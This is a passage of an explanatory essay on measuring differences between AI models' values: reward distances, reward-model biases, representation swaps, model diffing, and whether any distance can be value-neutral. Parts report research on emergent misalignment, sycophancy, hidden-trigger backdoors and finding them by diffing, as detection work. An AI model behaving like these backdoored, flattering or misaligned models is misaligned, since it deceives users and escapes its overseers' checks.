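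Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out when such ambiguity is harmless. Data are good enough for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data serve that purpose equally well. For example, seeing the agent choose A over B and C is enough to predict its choice while A is available, but not its choice between B and C once A is gone. A full ranking of the three would be enough for both predictions.

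What the tester can infer also depends on how behaviour is assumed to follow from reward. A common assumption is that better actions are exponentially more likely. For a single choice between telling and withholding, this is the Bradley–Terry model with an added factor β:

log-odds of telling = β · [R(tell) − R(withhold)],

where a larger β means fewer random departures from the best action. Model D's log-odds are twice A's. D could have rewards twice as large as A's, or the same rewards and a β twice as high, and no further observations of these choices would settle which. STARC metrics give a distance of 0 either way, because they ignore scale.

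Unless the tester assumes something about how well the agent pursues its goals, the agent's behaviour doesn't even show whether its reward function is R or −R. An agent that always does what is best according to R behaves exactly like one that always does what is worst according to −R. Most people would dismiss the second explanation, but they would be relying on an assumption about agents in general, since the data fit both explanations equally well.

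How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the comparison is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish imitating an agent, which only requires an inferred reward function that reproduces the agent's behaviour well, from understanding its motives, which requires the correct one. A company can ignore the ambiguity if it wants a new robot to do what the old one did in the same warehouse, but not if it plans to give the robot new tools or move it to a hospital, because reward functions that favoured the same behaviour before may then favour different behaviour.

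The ambiguity also makes distances between inferred reward functions unreliable. Two agents that always go to A might get the same inferred reward function or two very different ones, depending on how the inference software breaks ties. The tester should look for the smallest and largest possible distances between a reward function that fits one agent's behaviour and one that fits the other's, and report that range. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that observations from several environments reduce the ambiguity. For example, blocking access to A would show whether the agent prefers B or C.

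### Reward models for language models

A language model fits this framework in principle. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the model itself is a policy. But it contains no reward function that a tester could read directly. The closest equivalent is the reward model that many developers use in training. This separate network learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new answers. The developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

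*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten open reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and about 256,000 for Gemma 2) as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

The reward models scored tokens on such different scales that their raw scores couldn't be compared directly. The average score over the tokens that all the models share was about −30 for one model and 17 for another, and a third gave every token almost the same score. Christian and colleagues therefore compared how the models ranked the tokens, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that two models order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. All the correlations were positive,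 but they varied considerably. Models close together on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, tended to rank tokens alike, and sharing a base model made a further difference.

Two reward models from the same developer gave noticeably different answers. The one built on Gemma 2 ranked "LOVE" highest and gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" highest, and its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. As with utility vectors, an overall figure would barely reflect such differences, because most tokens don't express a value.

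A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), concentrated on words that psychologists have sorted by the values they express. It used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When asked for the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked words for individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words for relationships, such as "family", lower. The pattern was reversed when they were asked for the worst thing.

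To find out whether the base model caused this, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then persisted. Larger datasets reduced it, and about 100,000 preference pairs removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. The same amount of data did not close the gap between either of them and reward models built on Qwen. A developer who reuses preference data with a new base model therefore can't assume that the reward model will have the same values.

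Most of this evidence concerns one-word answers. The 2025 study found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers, but searching every possible answer quickly becomes impossible as answers get longer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 16 billion two-token answers.

### The reward implied by two sets of probabilities

Even identical reward models don't guarantee similar language models. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from where it started. Under the standard form of this limit, the ideal result is

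trained(y | x) ∝ base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. In log-odds, training adds β times the difference in score between telling and withholding. If two base models differ by 2 in their log-odds of telling, and the developer trains both with the same reward model and the same β, they still differ by 2 afterwards.

Christian and colleagues turn this relationship round in the 2026 study. Under mild conditions, any model N can be described as the result of training any other model M with the implicit reward

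r(x, y) = c(x) + k · log[ N(y | x) / M(y | x) ],

where c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt and k is a positive constant. The tester can't determine c or k, but canonicalisation removes the first and normalisation the second. To turn A into B, for example, the reward for telling has to exceed the reward for withholding by 2d − 2s, up to scale. It has to favour telling when the news is more painful than important, and withholding when it is more important than painful. To turn A into D, the difference has to be 4s − 2d, which simply reinforces what A already prefers.

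The implicit reward describes how one model differs from another, so it isn't yet a distance between two sets of values. To use STARC, a tester has to express both models relative to a common reference, and the result depends on the reference. With a reference that tells and withholds equally often, the distance between A and D is 0. With B as the reference, their implicit rewards for telling are 2s − 2d and 6s − 4d, and the distance over the three situations used above is 0.33. The base model is an obvious reference for a developer comparing two fine-tuned versions of it, but there is no obvious reference for comparing models from different companies.

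Raw log ratios also give too much weight to answers that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply each log ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities for that answer. They used this score to compare 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion weights. A positive score means that the Llama model gave the answer a higher probability than the Gemma model did. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size.

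The weighting makes the result easier to interpret but hides rare failures. If an answer's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, its weighted score is 0.003. An answer that rises from 50% to 60% scores 0.10, about thirty times as much. A tester looking for dangerous answers should list them in advance and keep their unweighted ratios.

### Where reward distances are useful

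These measures work best for agents in well-understood environments whose developers have both reward functions. A company that makes warehouse robots can compare a revised reward function with the current one before training. It should sample moves from both skilled and random behaviour, and add by hand the rare states that matter most, such as a person lying in the aisle. Deciding how much weight to give those states is a value judgement, and a later section discusses whether any distance can avoid such judgements. If the distance is well above the baseline from shaped copies, the company can find the moves that contribute most to it and decide whether it intended the change.

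Language-model developers can use the same steps to check a new reward model against the old one. They need a fixed set of realistic prompts with several full answers to each, including honest and evasive ones. For each reward model, they subtract the average score for each prompt and divide by the overall size of what remains, then measure the difference between the two sets of results. With 1,000 prompts and eight answers to each, this takes only 8,000 scores per reward model. The comparison can show that the new reward model scores flattery more favourably than the old one before any language model has trained on it. Customers who see only a finished assistant have no reward function to compare, so they should compare its answers directly. Inferring a reward function from those answers would add assumptions without adding evidence.

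## Comparing what happens inside the two models

Suppose two assistants have stayed within tolerance of each other on every behavioural test, and the tester has the weights of both. The tester can then record each network's representation of a situation, which is the pattern of activity the situation produces inside it. Comparing these representations does not reliably show whether the models have the same values. It is more useful for deciding what to test next, because it can point to differences that the tests so far have not brought out.

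### Moving part of one network's state into another

Most measures of representational similarity are correlational. CKA, which Tang and colleagues used on tables built from features and gradients, also works on activity alone. It measures whether situations that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other. It doesn't distinguish activity that affects the response from activity that doesn't.

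In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) proposes a causal test. The tester takes part of one network's activity, puts it into another network, and checks whether the second network then behaves as the first would have. The two networks may store the same information in different places, spread over many neurons, so the method first learns a rotation for each network, which re-expresses its activity on new axes without losing any of it. After training, the first few axes should hold the information that determines behaviour, and the others the rest.

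To move information from network M to network N, the tester runs both on their own inputs and computes

h_new = Q_N⁻¹ · [ (I − F) · Q_N h_N + F · Q_M h_M ],

where h_M and h_N are the recorded activities and Q_M and Q_N are the rotations (with a change of scale). F keeps the first few numbers and sets the others to 0, while I − F does the opposite. N then continues from h_new instead of its own activity. Training leaves both networks unchanged and adjusts only the rotations, until N's outputs after the swap match what M would have produced.

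The score is the share of new swaps after which the receiving network gives the expected output. Grant runs the swaps in both directions and within each network, then reports the lowest score. The swaps within a network help keep irrelevant activity out of the part being swapped.

An older method, model stitching, replaces the whole receiving layer and works in only one direction. It can succeed too easily because the mapping may use activity that the source network itself never uses. In one of Grant's comparisons, stitching worked almost perfectly with a two-dimensional mapping, while the new method needed about four dimensions. Comparing ten models would take ten rotations with the new method and 90 one-way mappings with stitching, although Grant's experiments compare only two models at a time.

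A perfect score still doesn't mean that two models respond alike. Suppose models A and B each store their log-odds of telling the user an unwelcome truth as one number in a late layer. When the news is important and painless, A's number is 4. Putting that number into B makes B tell the user with a probability of 0.98, the same as A. Every such swap works in both directions, but without a swap, B's number for the same news is 2, and B tells the user with a probability of 0.88.

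To tell A and B apart, the tester has to transfer a single variable, such as distress, between them. The method allows this if the tester can work out what the receiving network should do when only that variable changes. If B discards distress before the chosen layer, the swap from B to A fails because there is nothing to transfer.

### Networks that count

Grant developed the method on small networks that count. In the main task, a network receives between 1 and 20 objects followed by a signal, and must produce the same number of responses and then stop. Some networks were recurrent, meaning they process one symbol at a time and carry a running state forward. Others were small transformers, the design behind current language models. All exceeded 99.99% accuracy.

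Swapping internal states worked between recurrent networks that started from different random weights. It mostly failed between a recurrent network and a transformer, even though their states were fairly similar by CKA. Earlier work had found that such transformers recount the objects at every step instead of carrying a total forward, so replacing the state at one step doesn't replace the count.

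The recurrent network and the transformer are equal on this task when judged only by their outputs. The failed swaps don't change that, but they are a reason to try longer sequences, where keeping a running total and recounting each time may lead to different errors.

Grant also trained recurrent networks to respond with the count's remainder after division by 4, or with the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Each network had a recognisable internal number, but these numbers transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks. In an arithmetic experiment, the object count was easier to exchange with a network's count of remaining operations than with its running result. Two assistants might likewise both track a user's distress but store it in forms that don't transfer.

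### Toxic and non-toxic language models

To try the method on something closer to values, Grant fine-tuned three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on toxic text and three on non-toxic text. Each model then continued 1,000 prompts, and Grant swapped activity at every token up to a randomly chosen point. The score was how often the receiving model then predicted the tokens the source model had written.

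Toxic models exchanged states more successfully with other toxic models than with non-toxic ones. For non-toxic models, whether the other model was toxic made no significant difference. A tester would therefore learn more by comparing a suspect model with known toxic models than with known non-toxic ones.

The experiment is a proof of principle. All the models came from the same base model, and a few responses would probably have revealed which had received the toxic training, so it doesn't show that swaps can find toxicity that output tests miss. The "toxic" label was also broad, covering abusive comments, attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards, and even any answer that people had liked less than an alternative.

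### Nearly equal outputs from different representations

If two networks gave almost exactly the same probabilities for every output, a tester might expect their representations to match as well. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference of 2025, prove that they need not. The proof covers a broad class of models, including language models that predict the next token, in which

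p(y | x) ∝ exp( f(x) · g(y) ).

Here f(x) is the final representation of input x, and g(y) is a vector belonging to output y. Earlier theorems show that if two such models agree exactly and the vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, one representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other. Nielsen and colleagues studied models that agree only approximately, and measured the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

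The construction can be illustrated with two image classifiers whose label vectors point in different directions, like the hours on a clock. In one model "dog" is next to "cat", and in the other "ship" is next to "cat". Every picture still lies closest to its correct label in both models. If all the label vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the correct label and the divergence between their outputs shrinks towards 0, even though the representations of the pictures don't move.

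Nielsen and colleagues found in simulations that the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length of the vectors rose from 3 to 18, but the mean canonical correlation between the representations never exceeded 0.001. It would be 1 if the representations were linearly related.

The two models still differ in the outputs that neither is likely to give, and those outputs can matter a great deal when comparing values. Suppose two assistants each tell the truth with probability 0.9998. The first withholds it with probability 0.00019 and lies with probability 0.00001, and the second has these two figures reversed. The KL divergence between them is only 0.0005. But if an operator's instructions ruled out telling the truth, and the remaining probabilities kept their proportions, the first assistant would withhold the truth 95% of the time and the second would lie 95% of the time.

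The researchers then define a distance that does constrain the representations. It uses logarithms of probabilities, so unlikely outputs count as much as likely ones. For each output y, its main term is the standard deviation, over inputs x, of

log p(y | x) / ψ(y, p) − log p′(y | x) / ψ(y, p′),

where ψ(y, p) is the standard deviation of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) for a fixed reference output y₀. The distance takes the largest such value over the outputs, or a matching value with the roles of inputs and outputs exchanged if that is larger. Two further terms with a small weight make it a true metric. In the simulation it stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence almost vanished.

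If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions, but about 0.00012 for the 4,096 dimensions of a medium-sized language model. The theorem also covers only the final representation, not the earlier layers where a model might weigh stakes against distress.

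A similar rearrangement appeared in real training. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional representations ended with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so they show that models can perform about equally well with different representations, but not that models with nearly equal outputs can differ in this way. The new distance was 1.55, too large for the bound to be informative. In a synthetic task, wider networks were more similar to each other in both outputs and representations, so the problem may be smaller in large models.

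### Similar representations with different answers

Matching representations also don't show that two models will respond alike. Models A and B might both store the stakes (s) and the distress (d) as two numbers in a middle layer. CKA would then give a perfect score because the representations are identical, even if the next layer computes 4s − 2d in A and 2s in B.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) report a similar separation in real language models. They gave 16 models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Most of their averages cover 14 of the models. They divided each network at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance, from the network's activity alone, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between two models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after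 it.

CKA in the middle layers was higher when two models gave different answers (0.951 on average) than when they gave the same one (0.906). Models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest this is because arithmetic allows few correct methods, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results and that it needs testing.

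Much of the similarity was unrelated to what the models had learned. Untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. A tester who reports a CKA score should also report the score for untrained networks of the same design.

The study's claim about reasoning is less secure than its measurements of similarity. The researchers inferred differences in reasoning from the models' layers and the effects of removing activity, without comparing the models' written reasoning. A classifier trained on one model was 66% accurate at predicting whether another model's answers were correct, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common result. Removing the activity that the classifier relied on changed 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. These small changes may mean the models make little use of shared information about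 correctness, but the classifier had found very little of that information to remove.

Taken together, the two studies rule out both shortcuts. Nearly equal outputs don't guarantee similar representations, and similar representations don't guarantee equal outputs.

### Looking for differences instead of a distance

Model diffing produces a list of candidate differences between two models, which people can then check one by one. A similarity score doesn't identify what has changed. Diffing methods based on the models' internal activity usually start with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents this activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone.

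Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) extends the approach to models with different architectures. Earlier tools of this kind, called crosscoders, learn one dictionary of features for both models, but they tend to pair features that don't match, which hides what is unique to one model. The new tool has a shared section for features found in both models and a separate section for each model's own features.

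The researchers checked a feature by steering, which means suppressing or amplifying it while the model writes. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. Amplifying it made the model treat a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe as copyrighted.

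In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, amplifying a feature for American exceptionalism led the model to assert American superiority, but suppressing the feature had no notable effect. The model can evidently make such statements, but the test did not show that the feature affects its ordinary answers. Suppressing a feature is therefore more informative than amplifying it when comparing models' values.

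The tool found the party-alignment feature in all five repeated runs and the American one in four. It also found a party-alignment feature in a DeepSeek model, but this is weak independent confirmation because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3. Anthropic warns that one comparison can list thousands of features, only a small fraction of which may matter, and that the method doesn't show whether a developer intended a behaviour. Anthropic suggests the tool might have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, but has not applied it to frontier models.

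### Before and after harmful fine-tuning

OpenAI researchers used diffing on two versions of the same model to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task, such as giving bad health advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the original procedure. The researchers first picked the features whose activity changed most after the harmful training, because a typical dictionary has about two million features and steering with every one would have been impractical. They then steered with each selected feature and had a judge model grade the responses.

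The first step is weak because the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore tried a method that needs only the misaligned model. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompts, then estimated how much each feature's activity had contributed to the bad response rather than the good one. To do this, they multiplied how steeply the response's log-probability changes with the feature's activity by how far that activity was from its average. The 100 features with the highest estimates included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 whose activity had changed most.

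They repeated the test, using 148 pairs of responses, on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature ranked first in both tests. It was most active on emotionally charged political writing, and amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. In a scenario test, harmful advice and flattery would appear as two unrelated scores. A developer who knew that one feature increases both would have reason to retest flattery after any update that affected harmful advice.

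The newer method explains a behaviour someone has already noticed, whereas diffing can reveal one that nobody was looking for. A developer checking an update could use diffing to find candidates and the contribution estimate to decide which matter.

### Searching the outputs alone

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding differences between two models without access to their weights. Both start from the models' responses to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. The other method passes the responses through a separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often for one model's responses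 than for the other's.

The researchers judged the hypotheses by whether they held up on 500 new prompts, how interesting they were, and whether they described behaviour at a useful level of generality. For the new prompts, they report frequency, the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears, and accuracy, the share of those on which the hypothesis identifies the right model. An earlier score combined the two as frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). On that score, a behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model gets 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt and identifies the right model 55% of the time.

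The two methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness, but the simpler one gave more general descriptions. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method reported that the newer version used tables to organise information, while the other method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the older version's responses and 13.9% of the newer version's.

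Both methods found the harmful advice in a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The simpler method's hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). With so few prompts, the true accuracy could be as low as about 84%. Only the simpler method detected that the model's average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

In a third comparison, both methods missed the main difference, which was that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was female. The assumption rarely affected its responses to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. Their study therefore supports trying simple methods first when only outputs are available, but it doesn't compare them with tools that examine the models' internals.

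Model C is a harder case still, since it differs from A only when a rare marker is present. Even an internal search may miss the difference, because a feature dictionary can't describe a part of the network that is inactive on every collected input. The search is more likely to succeed if strings resembling the marker cause a slight reaction inside C, even if its answer stays the same. Anthropic cites earlier work in which diffing did reveal hidden backdoors.

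### States that a network never enters by itself

Researchers who swap or steer a network's activity draw conclusions from what the network does next. If the network never produces the altered activity by itself, its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Some published experiments have multiplied a feature's strength by as much as 15.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found the problem in three common methods. One adds the average difference in activity between two groups of inputs, another rebuilds the activity from a sparse autoencoder's features, and the third swaps activity between two inputs to the same network. All three produced states further from the natural ones than natural states were from one another. Geometry makes this hard to avoid. For example, if natural states fill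 a disc of radius 1, combining the horizontal position of a point on the right edge with the vertical position of a point at the top gives a state 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc.

Such a state is often harmless, either because later layers ignore the difference or because the state stays on the same side of every boundary that affects the response. To show when it does harm, the researchers built a small circuit that answers "yes" if any of three units is active. Natural "yes" inputs activate the first or second unit, but never the third. Adding the average difference between "yes" and "no" inputs changed the circuit's answer to "yes" for both "no" inputs. For one of them, the new answer came entirely from the third unit, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that this difference carries the decision.

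An alteration can also appear harmless in one context and change the answer in another, and nobody can check every context. A swap from A to B might succeed only because it activates a pathway in B that no real message activates. The tester would then wrongly conclude that B uses that pathway to weigh distress.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty while the rotation is being learned. For each swap, the tester finds natural states that have the intended combination of values, averages them, and penalises the altered state for being far from that average. In a language model based on Llama, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to the natural ones without reducing the accuracy of the swaps. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty used alone cut the gap between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. It also helped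 the rotation work on classes outside its training data.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet reliably tell harmful departures from harmless ones, and that they tested the modified penalty only in simple settings. They recommend that researchers report how far the altered states depart from natural ones and repeat each intervention in different contexts. Someone testing values can also check the result without intervening. If suppressing a feature makes a model more willing to tell the truth, the model should also tend to be more willing to do so on real messages where that feature is naturally weak.

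### When to look inside

Internal comparison is most useful when a developer is about to replace one version of a model with the next. The two versions usually share an architecture and much of their training, so their features are easier to match than those of unrelated models. The developer can list the features that have changed, steer with the most suspicious ones, and write scenarios or counterfactual pairs around the features that alter the responses. The final judgement then rests on how the models behave in these tests, which the developer might not have thought to run otherwise.

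Outside evaluators with access to the weights can also use these tools to look for differences that might rarely show in ordinary answers, such as a hidden assumption about who the user is. Customers choosing between two closed models can't use them, but they can run the simpler output search on 1,000 of their own requests and check the most important hypotheses by hand.

To learn what a search could miss, the developer can train a copy of the old model to have a small, known change in values, then run the same search on the original and the copy. For example, the copy could be trained to withhold bad news from distressed users slightly more often.

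## Whether a distance between values can be neutral

With every measure so far, the tester has had to choose which situations to include and how much each one counts. A neutral distance would need no such choices and would give everyone the same result whatever they cared about, as a tape measure does for length. At a workshop in 2018, four or five researchers spent a couple of hours trying to define when two algorithms are similar, a closely related problem, and gave up.

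### How one proof can turn into another

*Distance Functions are Hard*, a 2019 post on the Alignment Forum (a website for research on getting AI systems to pursue what people want), describes an attempt to measure how similar two algorithms are. The problem comes from a branch of decision theory in which an agent treats itself as an algorithm. Such an agent might want to cooperate with any algorithm that usually behaves as it does, so it needs a way to tell which algorithms are similar. The measure shouldn't depend on whether the code is in Java or Python.

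The group tried to sort algorithms into classes that share the same ideas. Programs correspond closely to mathematical proofs, so the group asked instead when two proofs are similar. They proposed that a small edit that keeps a proof valid also leaves its ideas more or less unchanged. Two proofs would then belong to the same class if a chain of such edits connects them.

Suppose a proof has 1,000 lines and each edit may change up to ten of them. Someone then finds a one-line proof of the same theorem that uses a completely different idea. The first edit adds this line at the end. The text is still a valid proof, though it now proves the theorem twice. The next 100 edits delete the long proof ten lines at a time, starting from the end so that every remaining line still follows from those before it. After 101 small, valid edits, only the short proof is left, so the rule puts two unrelated proofs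 in the same class.

The chain works like the ten small updates in the first section, where each version was within tolerance of the one before. Counting the edits, instead of allowing any number, doesn't solve the problem. Renaming a variable on every line of the long proof wouldn't change any of its ideas, but it would take 100 edits, almost as many as replacing the proof.

### The same problem with algorithms

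Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argued that no precise equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is quicksort, which sorts a list by picking one item (the pivot), separating the items smaller than it from the larger ones, and repeating this on each part. Some versions use the median of three items as the first pivot. Using five instead of three hardly seems to create a new algorithm. But if the number grows until it covers the whole list, finding the median is practically as hard as sorting the list, and few people would still call the result quicksort.

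Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, blocks such chains by requiring each step to follow a rewriting rule that preserves the function of every program, not just the one being rewritten. The distance between two programs is the length of the shortest description of the most complicated rule needed to get from one to the other. Adding a second program as inactive code and then switching to it no longer gives a small distance, because a simple rule for making the switch would change what many other programs do.

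This distance has no upper limit, so it doesn't merge all the programs into one class. But for nearly all functions of interest, no computer program can estimate it even roughly. Doubrovinski also leaves open whether it is the only reasonable choice, and acknowledges that the direct equivalent for proofs fails because an exhaustive search can find every proof of a theorem. A more basic obstacle to using the distance to compare values is that it applies only to programs that already behave identically.

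*Distance Functions are Hard* concludes, with medium confidence, that the distance people want in such cases is probably "inherently value-laden". If so, defining it is as hard as the alignment problem it was supposed to help solve. The post's evidence is limited to a few failed attempts and a look through a 700-page encyclopedia of distances, and a simple calculation makes a stronger case.

### Which of two models is nearer?

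Suppose a developer wants to replace model 1 and has two candidates. The table shows how far each candidate's probability of telling the user the truth differs from model 1's, in everyday advice and in high-stakes cases. It then shows three ways of combining the two gaps.

| Compared with model 1 | Everyday gap | High-stakes gap | Average weighted 99 to 1 | Average with equal weights | Largest gap |
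|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Model 3 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.018 | 0.405 | 0.80 |

If 99% of requests are for everyday advice and the developer weights by frequency, model 3 is much nearer to model 1. With equal weights, model 2 is nearer. With a tolerance of 0.05, the developer would accept only model 3 when weighting by frequency and only model 2 when weighting equally.

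Both columns describe the same models, and better measurement would not resolve the conflict. The order switches when high-stakes cases carry about 10% of the weight. These cases make up 1% of requests, so the developer has to decide, based on what the errors do to people, whether a high-stakes case matters more than about 11 times as much as an everyday one.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A model with gaps of 0.01 and 0 would be at least as close to model 1 as either candidate, whatever the weights. Such comparisons become rarer as the number of situations grows, because one model has to be at least as close as the other in every situation.

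### Averages and worst cases

Taking the largest gap seems to avoid the choice of weights, and there is a good argument for it. John Wentworth, commenting on the forum post *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a developer who optimises a stand-in for the real goal loses at most 2ε if the stand-in never differs from that goal by more than ε. The stand-in's value can be at most ε too high for the chosen outcome and at most ε too low for the best one.

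An average gives no such guarantee, because optimisation can lead to the situations where the stand-in fails. In Wentworth's example, the British offered a reward for dead snakes, and people farmed snakes to collect it. Users can do something similar to an assistant by searching for requests that produce the answers they want. If high-stakes requests rose from 1% to 12% of all requests, model 3's average gap would rise from 0.018 to 0.105, overtaking model 2's, which would fall to 0.088.

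The largest gap still contains a value judgement, since it treats equal differences in probability as equally serious. By this measure, a gap of 0.15 in comments on home-made cakes is worse than a gap of 0.10 in warnings about overdoses. To correct this, the tester has to weight each gap again by how much it matters. Even if someone could compute the largest gap over every possible input, it tends to be large for almost any two models, so it may not help the tester choose between candidates.

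Intermediate measures involve a similar choice. A tester can square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives large gaps more influence. With the 99-to-1 weights, model 2 is then 0.10 from model 1 and model 3 is 0.08 away, so model 3 is still nearer. With cubes and a cube root, the distances are 0.10 and 0.17, so model 2 is nearer. There is no mathematical reason to prefer squares to cubes here.

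### Treating every situation equally

Equal weights may not be neutral, even though they favour nothing in particular. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) compares a true reward function with a stand-in by the angle between them, giving every state and action the same weight. One reader of the forum post that introduces the paper objected that two reward functions could then seem closely aligned because they agree on a vast number of improbable states, even if they disagree on the few that are likely to occur.

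Oliver Hayman replied that uniform weights follow naturally from the mathematics. He argued that realistic behaviour visits only a few states, whereas uniform weights show whether two reward functions agree across most states, which gives some indication of how far the agreement generalises. He accepted that a uniform distribution is probably far from anything an agent would encounter. He had also described the angle as the most natural "true" metric for rewards. After a reader replied that some earlier distances were full metrics too, he wrote that this made his point "much less useful".

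His argument is reasonable for a developer who doesn't know where an agent will be used. But with uniform weights, the decision also depends on how the developer happens to divide up the situations. The equal-weight column in the table treats everyday advice as one category and high-stakes cases as another. If the developer splits everyday advice into nine topics and gives all ten categories equal weight, model 2 is 0.090 from model 1 and model 3 is 0.089 from it.

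Any judgement that two models are especially alike has to treat some properties as more important than others. This follows from Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, which Imafuku (2025) discusses in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*. For the invented models A, B, C and D, a property is any way of picking out some, all or none of them. For example, "reacts to distress" picks out A, C and D. There are 16 such properties, and any two models share exactly four. If every property counts equally, A is therefore no more similar to D than to B. The theorem gets its name because, by this standard, a duckling resembles a swan as much as it resembles another duckling.

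### Learning the distance, or fixing its purpose

One commenter on *Distance Functions are Hard* argued that its real lesson is that hand-written rules are brittle. In face recognition, a network learns a distance between pictures from examples, so nobody has to define what makes two faces similar. A developer could do the same for values by showing people the responses of models 1, 2 and 3 and asking which candidate has changed more. If people consistently say model 3, the fitted weight on high-stakes cases will be above 10%.

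Learning the distance would save the developer from inventing the weights. A face recognition system has correct answers to learn from, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. But two groups of raters can disagree about a change in values without either being mistaken, so the developer has to choose whom to ask. Another commenter thought that specifying a good distance is not much easier than specifying a good objective. The post's author accepted that learned distances work for some practical purposes and narrowed the claim to distances that someone has to specify in full.

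Another commenter suggested that almost all agents, even those with very different goals, could use the same metric in their thinking with negligible disadvantage, although they would never agree on what to pursue. Someone else objected that "almost all" assumes a way of counting possible goals, which is itself a set of values. The suggestion is more convincing for a detailed record than for a single number. A hospital and a games company can both use a table that lists the gap between two models in each kind of situation, and each can apply its own weights.

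It also helps to decide what a measure is for before choosing it. One commenter compares distance by air with travel time and notes that nobody needs one measure for every journey. Blass and colleagues make the same point about algorithms, using two ways of combining a pair of programs. One runs quickly but may need a lot of memory, and the other needs little memory but takes longer. Someone short of time or memory should treat them as different algorithms, while someone with plenty of both could call the difference an implementation detail.

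A precise enough purpose can nearly determine which distance to use. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the purpose is to limit regret in a known environment, all sound and complete distances between reward functions agree up to constant factors. But someone must first choose the environment and decide that regret is what matters. A general-purpose assistant has no single environment, and its users disagree about which losses are serious.

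### Equal reasons or only equal responses

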